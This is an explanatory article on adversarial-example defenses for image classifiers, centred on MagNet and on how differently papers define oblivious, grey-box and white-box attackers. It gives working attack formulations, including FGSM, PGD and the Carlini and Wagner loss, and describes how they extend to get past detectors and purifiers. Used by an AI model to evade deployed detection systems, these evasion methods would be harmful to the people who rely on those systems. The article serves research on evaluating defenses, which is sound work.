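# Adversarial Defenses Tested Only Against Attackers Unaware of the Defense

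## What does it mean for an attacker to be unaware of a defense?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, such as the digit in a scan or the animal in a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can make them output a wrong label by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they have proposed defenses against such images for more than a decade. Many of these defenses leave the classifier unchanged and add a step before it. A detector rejects inputs that it scores as adversarial, while a purifier rewrites each input to try to remove the adversarial change.

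Testing such a defense means attacking it, so the tester has to decide what the attacker knows. One common choice is an attacker who knows the whole classifier, including every parameter, but doesn't know that a detector or purifier is in front of it. Several defenses gained their reputation by resisting this attacker and lost it when someone attacked the defense itself. This happened because of how people build adversarial examples.

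### A "3" that comes out as a "7"

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) gave an early, simple example in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They trained a classifier to separate 3s from 7s using 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 grey-scale images. The linear classifier multiplied each of an image's 784 pixel values by a fixed weight, added up the results and a constant, and output "3" if the total was positive and "7" if it was negative. An attacker who knows the weights can easily reduce the total by lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Biggio and colleagues did this in small steps, each changing the image by 10 grey levels in total (a single pixel has a range of 255), up to a limit of 5,000 levels, or about six per pixel on average. The label changed to "7", though even at the end of the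 run the image only weakly resembled a 7.

A classifier outputs a label $C(x)$ for a natural image $x$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of ten detectors, defines $x'$ as an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq C(x)$. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, so that $C(x') = t$.

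"Close" needs a measure. The distortion of an adversarial example is the size of the change $\delta = x' - x$, and most papers measure it with an $L_p$ norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Three distance measures are common, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST digit white makes all three equal 1, but raising each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 gives $L_0 = 784$, $L_2 = 2.8$ and $L_\infty = 0.1$. None of them matches human perception exactly.

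Attackers sometimes need very little distortion. In an extreme case from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, an $L_\infty$ distortion of 1/255, and Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mislabeled the images.

Papers usually report how well a defended system performs in one of two ways. Some fix a distortion budget and report robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the system still handles correctly (if the system includes a detector, rejecting an adversarial input counts as correct). Others let the attack run until it succeeds and report how much distortion it needed. These measures can give different impressions of the same defense. For example, a defense that doubles the distortion an attack needs is an improvement, even if its robust accuracy at a large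 budget is zero.

### Following the gradient

A neural network is not a weighted sum, so no fixed list of weights tells the attacker which way to push each pixel. The gradient does that job locally. Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Developers train a network by computing how $J$ changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how $J$ changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

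$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Every pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$, so the $L_\infty$ distortion is $\epsilon$. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient at each one, and clip the result to keep it within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known attack of this type.

In practice, "unaware of the defense" mostly means that the attacker computes gradients for the classifier alone. The resulting perturbation is not optimized to get past a purifier or detector that the attacker left out of the computation.

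The attack that did the most damage to early defenses is the one from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper. They built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image. The $L_2$ version searches for the image that solves

$$\text{minimize } \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max\{Z(x')_i : i \neq t\} - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

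The logits $Z(x')_i$ are the raw scores that the network computes for each class before the final softmax step turns them into probabilities. The squared distortion keeps the image close to the original. The loss $\ell$ compares the logit of the target class $t$ with the highest logit among the other classes.

Suppose an image of a 3 has a logit of 9 for "3", 4 for "7" and less for everything else, and the attacker's target is "7". The loss is the difference, 5, and gradient descent changes the pixels to raise the logit for "7" and lower the one for "3". If $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling when the two logits are equal. Only the distortion is then left to reduce, so the search settles on an image that the network just barely labels "7". If $\kappa = 20$, the loss keeps falling until "7" leads by 20. So $\kappa$, which Carlini and Wagner call the confidence, is the margin by which the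 attacker wants the wrong label to win. A bigger margin usually requires more distortion.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the distortion term dominates and the label never changes. A value that is too large leads the search far from the original image. The attacker finds a good value by binary search. The loss uses logits because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, and no single value of $c$ would work well with them.

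The formula is easy to extend. An attacker who knows about a detector can add a term for the detector's score, and one who knows about a purifier can compute the logits on the purified image instead of the raw one.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

All of this assumes that the attacker has the network. Attackers can often do without it, because adversarial examples transfer. If one model mislabels an image, a second model will often mislabel it too, even if it was trained in a different way on different data. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a model they have and uses it against one they don't. Biggio and colleagues tried this on classifiers that flag malicious PDF files. Their attacker collected only 100 files, a fifth of the size of the original training set, labeled them by querying the target, trained a surrogate classifier on them, and attacked the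 surrogate. The resulting files evaded the real classifier nearly as often as files built with full knowledge of it.

Raising the attack's confidence setting, $\kappa$, helps adversarial examples transfer, because an example misclassified by a large margin on one network can lose some of that margin on another and still be misclassified. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, the success rate of transfer between ordinary networks rose steadily as $\kappa$ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. The attack needed $\kappa = 40$ to reach a similar rate against a network with defensive distillation.

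Meng and Chen (2017) point out in *MagNet*, a defense that combines detectors with a component that rewrites the input, that a classifier and its defense together form a new composite classifier. An attacker who does not know about the defense is therefore unknowingly carrying out a transfer attack from the bare classifier to the composite one. A purifier may well stop examples from transferring, but that alone is no evidence that the composite is hard to attack directly.

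### Three attackers, and where they came from

A threat model specifies the conditions under which a defense is claimed to hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals (such as targeted or untargeted), capabilities (such as a distortion budget) and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Knowledge is awkward to specify for detectors and purifiers, because an attacker's knowledge of the target classifier (the classifier that the defense protects) is separate from their knowledge of the defense.

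Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors distinguished three kinds of attacker. The *zero-knowledge* attacker builds adversarial examples on the unprotected classifier and does not know there is a detector. The *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows about the detector, has its parameters, and uses a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. The *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it, and relies on the attack transferring to the real detector.

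The result of one of the three tests can make another unnecessary. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack has already failed, since a better-informed attacker can always mount the same attack. Carlini and Wagner reason that if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore only informative for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge one.

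Carlini and Wagner credit the three attackers to the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues repeat the credit for the zero-knowledge attacker. This is only partly right. Biggio and colleagues describe two attackers, one with perfect and one with limited knowledge of the classifier, and their experiments had no separate defense. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the trained classifier or its data, and so knows less about the classifier than Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, who has full knowledge of it. The defense-unaware attacker seems to have been added in 2017. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) also says that Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper defined this threat model, in order to study an extremely weak attacker.

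"Zero-knowledge" soon acquired a second meaning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) use it for an attacker who has no substantial knowledge of the classifier and attacks it by sending queries. They add that the name is an exaggeration, because even this attacker knows what task the classifier performs and, if it classifies images, that the inputs are pixels.

### One attacker, several names

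The more familiar labels are also ambiguous. "White-box" normally means the attacker has complete knowledge of a model, and "black-box" means the attacker has none. This is clear enough when there is only one model, but when there is both a classifier and a defense, the label could refer to either, and authors have used it in different ways.

Meng and Chen assume throughout that the attacker knows the target classifier, and they call an attack black-box if the attacker does not know the defense's parameters. The black-box attacks they ran were existing ones, built on the undefended classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) also built attacks on the undefended classifier, but they call them white-box because they apply the label to the classifier rather than the defense. Their purifier paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, appeared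 at the 2018 CVPR conference on computer vision. They concede in a footnote that these attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" in Carlini and Wagner's sense.

Other papers use the middle term, "gray-box". In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (November 2017), a gray-box attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defense. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar definition, and recent work on purifiers still uses the term this way. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) call an attack on the classifier gray-box if the attacker has no access to the purification. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more explicit in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, where they describe their gray-box attacker as "purifier-unaware". Another survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*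 (2025), instead defines a gray-box attacker as one with partial knowledge of the target model, such as its architecture but not its parameters, and doesn't mention a defense in the definition.

MagNet's own grey-box attacker is a different character altogether. This one knows the defense's structure, its hyperparameters, its training set and how long the training ran, and lacks only the trained parameters. Someone with that much information could train a copy of the defense at home. (Read strictly, Meng and Chen's black-box definition covers this attacker as well, since both lack the parameters. The difference shows up in the attacks that they ran.)

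| Source | Its name for the attacker | Knowledge of the target classifier | Knowledge of the defense | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | zero-knowledge | full | none | oblivious |
| Meng and Chen, as tested | black-box | full | none used | oblivious |
| Liao and colleagues | white-box | full | none | oblivious |
| *Countering Adversarial Images* | gray-box | architecture and parameters | none | oblivious |
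| Hoang and colleagues | gray-box | access to the classifier | no access | oblivious |
| Lin and colleagues | grey-box | model and task | none | oblivious |
| Meng and Chen, as defined | gray-box | full | everything except the trained parameters | grey-box |
| Carlini and Wagner | limited-knowledge | full, if the detector is a separate model | type and training method | close to grey-box |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | grey-box | partial | not part of the definition | none |
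| Biggio and Roli | zero-knowledge, black-box | almost none | not part of the definition | none |

A claim of "robustness to grey-box attacks" can therefore mean that a defense held up against someone able to rebuild it, or against someone who had never heard of it. The lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticized the same ambiguity in "black box" and asked authors to state exactly how much access they allow. If a paper doesn't say, the best check is to see which function's gradient the attack followed. An attacker who knows about the purifier but ignores it will produce the same images as one who has never heard of it, whatever access the stated threat model allows.

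From here on, an *oblivious* attacker knows the target classifier but doesn't know that a defense is in place. A *grey-box* attacker, as defined in MagNet, knows everything about the defense except its trained parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defense, including their parameters. Differences in how sources use these terms are noted where they occur. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defense is fixed, using whatever the threat model lets the attacker know about the defense. It is not a fourth level of knowledge, since both grey-box and white-box attackers can mount one. A grey-box attacker can do so by training a copy of the defense and attacking the copy.

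## How does MagNet work, and which attacks did it stop?

Meng and Chen wanted a defense that would fit in front of any image classifier and stop even attacks that nobody had invented yet. Earlier defenses lacked one or both of these properties. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data, so the developer has to retrain the classifier and guess which attacks to include. Detectors trained on adversarial examples tended to miss attacks that weren't in their training data. MagNet leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only on normal images.

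### The manifold of normal images

Every possible image of MNIST's size is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Nearly all of these points look like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width. According to the manifold hypothesis, normal images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

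*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls this hypothesis "controversial" for natural images, but also lists experiments that support it for many image datasets. MagNet also relies on the assumption that adversarial examples are usually off the manifold. This is plausible, because most directions in pixel space lead away from the manifold and following the classifier's gradient does nothing to keep an attacker on it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites two later papers that found adversarial examples off the manifold, though only for synthetic data and small datasets.

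Meng and Chen concluded that a classifier can fail in two ways. An image may be far from the manifold, like a picture with no digit in it, and the classifier must label it anyway because it can't refuse. Or the image may be just off the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant images and a reformer to move the nearby ones back towards the manifold. The slides for Meng and Chen's talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, summarize this as "Sanitize your inputs." The name MagNet compares the manifold to a magnet, which can pull in only the iron particles close to it.

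### The autoencoder

MagNet uses autoencoders to approximate the manifold of handwritten digits, because nobody can write it down directly. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input through a simpler internal representation. An encoder $e$ turns an image $x$ into that representation and a decoder $d$ turns it back into an image, so the output is $ae(x) = d(e(x))$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $ae(x)$ over a set of normal images. The network learns to reproduce what normal images contain, and should be worse at reproducing anything else.

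Meng and Chen used tiny networks. The MNIST reformer averages the image over 2×2 blocks and keeps three channels, which reduces 784 numbers to 588. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the autoencoder has three layers and roughly 250 parameters. It doesn't compress the image, since its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image does, so it could in principle just copy its input. To prevent this, Meng and Chen added a little random noise to the training images and trained the network to output the clean originals. In effect, the CIFAR-10 autoencoder is more a small learned noise filter than a model of what photographs look like.

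### Two kinds of detector

The simpler detector measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces an image. This is the reconstruction error:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

A large error suggests that the image is far from the manifold, so the detector rejects every image whose error exceeds a threshold. As $p$ increases, the error depends less on the whole image and more on the pixel with the largest error. Meng and Chen found that two detectors, one with $p = 1$ and one with $p = 2$, were enough.

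The developer sets the threshold without using any attacks. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate, meaning the share of normal images that the detector may wrongly reject, and run the detector on normal images held out from training. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.mag_net*, a public implementation from Huawei, then sorts the reconstruction errors and counts down from the largest. With 5,000 held-out digits and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-largest error. (Meng and Chen write that they take the "highest" threshold that satisfies the limit, but they must mean the lowest, because raising the threshold can only reduce false positives.) The developer has to accept whatever detection rate results from this threshold.

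This detector misses adversarial examples with small reconstruction errors. For these, Meng and Chen added a second type that also consults the target classifier $f$. It runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction, and compares the two sets of class probabilities. If the image is normal, its reconstruction is nearly identical and the probabilities should be too. An adversarial example may look almost the same after reconstruction and still get very different probabilities. The detector measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

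$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{M(i)}$$

Here $P = f(x)$ and $Q = f(ae(x))$. The divergence is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when no class has nonzero probability under both.

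There is a numerical snag. The softmax step pushes the top class's probability very close to 1 whenever its logit is well ahead, and then $P$ and $Q$ look alike even if the logits moved a lot. Meng and Chen's remedy is to divide all logits by a temperature $T > 1$ first:

$$\text{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j / T)}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that "dog" leads by 20. After the autoencoder, "dog" leads by only 5. At $T = 1$ the probability of "dog" is above 99% both times, and the divergence is only 0.002. At $T = 10$ the probability falls from 88% to 62%, and the divergence is 0.046, twenty times larger. If a stronger attack gives "dog" a lead of 100 before the autoencoder and 60 after it, $T = 10$ is no longer enough (the divergence is below 0.001), while $T = 40$ gives 0.013. In Meng and Chen's experiments,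 the lower temperature likewise worked better on low-confidence attacks and the higher one on high-confidence attacks, and they used both on CIFAR-10.

### The reformer, and two images on their way through

An image that passes every detector goes to the reformer, which is an autoencoder. The target classifier then labels the autoencoder's output $ae(x)$ instead of $x$. Meng and Chen also considered a reformer that adds random noise, but it would change normal and adversarial images alike, and a good reformer should barely change a normal image.

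For example, suppose an attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a scanned 3. To use made-up numbers, suppose also that clean digits have an $L_2$ reconstruction error of about 1 and that the threshold is 2.

The attacker first runs Carlini and Wagner's attack with its confidence setting $\kappa$ at 0. The search stops as soon as the score for "7" matches the score for "3", at a distortion of 1.2. The autoencoder smooths away most of the perturbation, which raises the reconstruction error from 1 to perhaps 1.5. That is below the threshold, so the detectors let the image through. But the score for "7" was barely higher, so removing even part of the perturbation makes "3" score highest again, and the classifier labels the reformed image correctly.

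Next the attacker sets $\kappa$ to 40 and gets an image with a distortion of 4, on which "7" leads by a wide margin. The reformer alone would fail, because it might cut the lead from 40 to 15 and the label would still be "7". But a detector checks the image first and rejects it because its reconstruction error is about 3.5.

### Results against attacks on the bare classifier

In their main tests, Meng and Chen computed every attack on the undefended classifier and then gave the resulting images to the defended system, so the attacker was oblivious to the defense. They used untargeted attacks, which transfer better than targeted ones and are therefore harder to stop.

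The attacks came from four methods: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack in versions for three distance measures. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On MNIST, MagNet had two reconstruction-error detectors, each allowed to reject up to 0.1% of normal images. On CIFAR-10, it had one reconstruction-error detector with a limit of 0.5% and two divergence detectors with a limit of 1% each.

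The table gives accuracy in percent. Rejecting an adversarial image again counts as correct.

| Attack | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal images) | 99.4 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| FGSM, smaller budget | 96.8 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| FGSM, larger budget | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative $L_\infty$, smaller budget | 95.2 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
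| Iterative $L_\infty$, larger budget | 72.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative $L_2$, smaller budget | 86.7 | 99.2 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterative $L_2$, larger budget | 76.6 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner $L_2$ | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner $L_\infty$ | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner $L_0$ | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

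On MNIST, accuracy with MagNet was 92.0% against the $L_0$ attack and above 99% against the other nine. This is less impressive than it looks, because six of the ten attacks barely worked on the undefended classifier, which still got between 72% and 96.8% of those images right. The $L_\infty$ budgets were 0.005 and 0.01, or about one and three grey levels out of 255. For comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, used an FGSM budget of 32 grey levels on MNIST, and its undefended classifier was still right 77% of the time. The informative tests are DeepFool and the three Carlini and Wagner attacks, and MagNet did very well on those too.

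CIFAR-10 was a harder test. Every attack took the undefended classifier below 50%, and MagNet brought accuracy back to between 76.3% and 100%.

Several of these figures are higher than MagNet's accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, it handled 100% of the stronger FGSM images correctly but only 86.8% of untouched photographs. This is because rejecting an adversarial image counts as a success, while rejecting a normal one counts as a mistake. A detector that catches every adversarial image therefore gets a perfect score under attack, even if the classifier behind it is mediocre. In every pair of budgets, the attack with the larger budget did no better than the one with the smaller budget, and usually did worse, because more distortion makes an image easier to detect and each detection counts as a success for MagNet.

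MagNet reduced accuracy on normal images only slightly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the error rate from 9.4% to 13.2%, which is 40% more mistakes. Meng and Chen's description of the loss as small therefore fits only MNIST. The detectors were set to reject at most 2.5% of normal images between them, which can't account for the whole increase on CIFAR-10, so the reformer must have caused some of the errors too.

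### Turning up the confidence

One experiment varied the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. Since an oblivious attack on MagNet is a transfer attack, raising $\kappa$ should have made the attack more successful, as it had against defensive distillation.

On MNIST, MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% for every $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. On CIFAR-10, where Meng and Chen tested $\kappa$ up to 100, accuracy dipped at intermediate values but stayed above 80%. When $\kappa$ is low, the reformer fixes most images. As $\kappa$ rises, the wrong label wins by more than the reformer can undo, but the extra distortion also makes the images easier to detect, and at high $\kappa$ the detectors catch nearly all of them. The dip occurs between these extremes, where the reformer fixes fewer images and the detectors don't yet catch enough of the rest. Meng and Chen call this range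 a "window of opportunity" for the attacker. They expected a dip on MNIST too and suggest that the classifier and MagNet were strong enough to prevent it.

The depth of the dip seems to depend a lot on who trains the system. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own MagNet with the published code and settings, and with advice from Meng. They report that they "cannot reproduce" the original results. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, give the numbers for what appears to be the same retrained system, again with an oblivious attacker:

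| Confidence $\kappa$ | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 80.1 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 91.4 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 96.2 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 72.3 |
| 60 | not tested | 89.6 |
| 80 | not tested | 97.3 |

The MNIST results show the dip that Meng and Chen had expected, with a low of 90.0% at $\kappa = 15$. The CIFAR-10 curve has the same shape as the original, but its low is 48% instead of 80%. An attacker who knew nothing about MagNet could therefore have beaten this copy about half the time by trying a few values of $\kappa$. The gap may be partly due to the copy's weaker CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 86.9% accuracy on normal images, compared with 90.6% for the original.

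Lu and colleagues reduced the dip on MNIST by adding the two divergence detectors that Meng and Chen had used only on CIFAR-10. Accuracy then stayed above 96% at every $\kappa$ tested. But the added detectors also lowered accuracy on normal digits from 99.1% to 97.8%, more than doubling the number of errors.

Tests of the detectors without the reformer also found a gap between the datasets. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that MagNet's detectors caught 91.8% of adversarial examples on MNIST but only 50.4% on CIFAR-10, while the rival detector it proposed caught 69.1% and 60.9% at the same false-positive rates. In *MEAD* (2022), a detector benchmark, MagNet was close to perfect against $L_\infty$ attacks on MNIST, but catching 95% of them would have meant rejecting about 10% of normal images on average, a hundred times the limit that Meng and Chen set for each detector. MagNet is still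 used as a baseline. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) found that it correctly told adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones 81.0% of the time for PGD, 56.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 44.7% for FGSM. Guessing would score 50% if the test had equal numbers of adversarial and clean images.

These tests are a little unfair to MagNet, since the reformer is meant to handle what the detectors let through. Still, they suggest the CIFAR-10 results in the original paper were close to the best the design could do. Developers have kept the reformer idea too. *TopoReformer* (2025) describes an autoencoder-based purifier for systems that read text in images, and lists MagNet among its predecessors.

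### What Meng and Chen made of their results

Meng and Chen conjectured that MagNet's results would probably carry over to attacks they hadn't tried, because they had not trained it on any attack. That is some reason to expect MagNet to generalize better than a detector trained on specific attacks. But none of the ten attacks in each set took the autoencoder into account, so success against them is weak evidence that MagNet would stop an attack that did.

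The MagNet paper is more cautious in its discussion section, which says the defense works only if some function can measure an image's distance from the manifold and another can move the image closer to it without visibly changing it. The paper takes MagNet's high accuracy as evidence that autoencoders do both, but says that, without stronger justification or proof, it can't rule out that "the state-of-the-art attacks are not powerful enough".

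That explanation turned out to be largely right. Six months after MagNet appeared, Carlini and Wagner (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, 2017) trained their own copies of the defense and, by attacking those copies, got past MagNet more than 99% of the time. Lu and colleagues later found an attack that usually succeeded without any knowledge of the defense.

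## Why did MagNet's authors argue for a grey-box attacker, and did they test one?

Meng and Chen tested MagNet against a white-box attacker by running Carlini and Wagner's attack on the reformer and the classifier together, and every adversarial example it produced fooled the system. They concluded that a defense is unlikely to withstand an attacker who knows all its parameters, and designed a version of MagNet to defend against a grey-box attacker, who knows everything except the parameters.

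### The argument against white-box defenses

A white-box attacker can attack the composite of MagNet and the classifier just as it would attack the classifier alone. To resist such attacks, the composite would have to agree with human judgment on nearly every unnatural image, and Meng and Chen saw no sign that anyone would build such a classifier soon. As long as the composite is imperfect, they write, adversarial examples are "guaranteed to exist", and a defender can only make them hard to find. Defensive distillation had tried to make them hard to find without keeping any secrets, but Carlini and Wagner had just broken it, so Meng and Chen turned to secrecy.

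Meng and Chen conclude too quickly that an imperfect classifier is defenseless. They define an adversarial example as any unnatural image that the classifier and people label differently, whether or not it is close to a natural one. Every imperfect classifier makes such mistakes. But an attacker usually needs a mistake within a small distance of a particular photograph, and there may not be one. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps nothing secret from attackers and was still 71.1% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. There was much less evidence of this kind in 2017, so Meng and Chen's pessimism was understandable.

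Other researchers have argued for secrecy. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, hold that every secure algorithm contains some secret, and therefore expect white-box defenses to have few practical uses. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, point to theoretical work suggesting that a classifier could be safe in practice even if adversarial examples exist, as long as finding them takes too much computation. They add that nobody has yet built one for images.

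### A collection of different autoencoders

A good cipher is secure because an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, and there are too many to try. Meng and Chen wanted the same effect from autoencoders. The defender trains a collection of them and picks one at random for each session, each batch of images or even each image. If the attacker can't predict the choice, and an image that fools one autoencoder rarely fools another, the attacker needs an image that fools them all. Finding one should get harder as the collection grows larger and more varied.

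Some variety comes for free, because training starts from random parameters and ends with a different network each time. To get more, Meng and Chen trained $n$ autoencoders together with this loss:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}(x, ae_i(x)) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x),\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum measures how badly the autoencoders reproduce the image $x$, and the second measures how far their outputs are from the average output. A larger $\alpha$ allows more variety but also more reconstruction error.

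For example, suppose a single pixel has value 0.5, there are two autoencoders, and $\alpha = 0.2$. If both output 0.4, each has a squared error of 0.01 and the loss is 0.02. If one outputs 0.4 and the other 0.6, the squared errors stay the same, but each output is 0.1 away from the average. The second sum is then 0.02, and the loss falls to $0.02 - 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.016$.

The effect is weaker than it sounds. Writing $\bar{a}(x)$ for the average output, some algebra (not in the MagNet paper) turns the loss into

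$$L(x) = n \cdot \text{MSE}(x, \bar{a}(x)) + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}(ae_i(x), \bar{a}(x))$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, disagreement between the autoencoders still adds to the loss, just 20% less than in ordinary training. The loss is lowest when all of them reproduce the image perfectly, and then they are all the same. The loss also doesn't measure whether adversarial examples built on one autoencoder fail on the others, which is what the defender needs. Meng and Chen don't report a run with $\alpha = 0$, so it is hard to tell whether the extra term helped.

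### The experiment

Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture. They trained each one separately for 3 passes through the data and then all eight together for 10 more, with $\alpha = 0.2$. The defended system used one of the eight, chosen at random, as its reformer. This lowered accuracy on normal images only slightly, from 90.6% to 89.0%.

They then removed the detectors, because Carlini and Wagner's published attack handles a single network, whereas a detector and a reformer make separate decisions. Without detectors, MagNet has no protection against high-confidence images, so Meng and Chen thought it fair to test only at confidence $\kappa = 0$, where the wrong label barely scores highest.

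When the attacker built the images using the same autoencoder as the defender, accuracy was 0.0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. When the two autoencoders differed, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. This is higher than the accuracy on normal images, probably because the attack used only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. When the defender chose its autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%.

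The 81% follows from the other two results. Meng and Chen label the autoencoders A to H. On images built to fool A, accuracy was 0.0% with A itself and between 92.1% and 93.3% with each of the other seven. The average across all eight is 81.1%, the same figure reported for random choice. The attack always succeeds when the defender draws A, which happens one time in eight, and succeeds about 7% of the time otherwise.

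One in eight is a high chance of success for an attacker who can try again. If the defender redraws for every image, someone who submits the same image ten times will meet the autoencoder they attacked at least once with probability

$$1 - (7/8)^{10} \approx 74\%$$

Meng and Chen don't give this calculation, which follows from the odds alone. Drawing once per session is no safer if the attacker has all eight autoencoders, because they can prepare a version of the image for each, and one of the eight will almost certainly work. A choice among eight autoencoders is equivalent to a 3-bit key, while a modern cipher typically uses 128 bits or more.

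### Not the attacker they had defined

Meng and Chen ran a test that they called grey-box, but its attacker knows more than their definition allows. The attacker has the trained parameters of an autoencoder that the defender uses.

This attacker is also too weak, because it only ever tries to fool one autoencoder. Meng and Chen had argued that choosing an autoencoder at random would force an attacker to find images that fool the whole collection, but their experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to fool all eight.

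To test MagNet under this definition, an attacker would train a separate collection of autoencoders by the same method, build images that fool all of them, and try those images on the defender's autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet in roughly this way later in 2017, using 32 autoencoders of their own.

The published attack was restricted to one network, but an attacker can easily extend it to several autoencoders by minimizing the sum of their losses. However, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warns that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective, and proposes searching for the perturbation that minimizes the accuracy of whichever classifier resists it best. It also supports Meng and Chen's view that switching between models is a reasonable strategy, since an attack on one model may do poorly on another.

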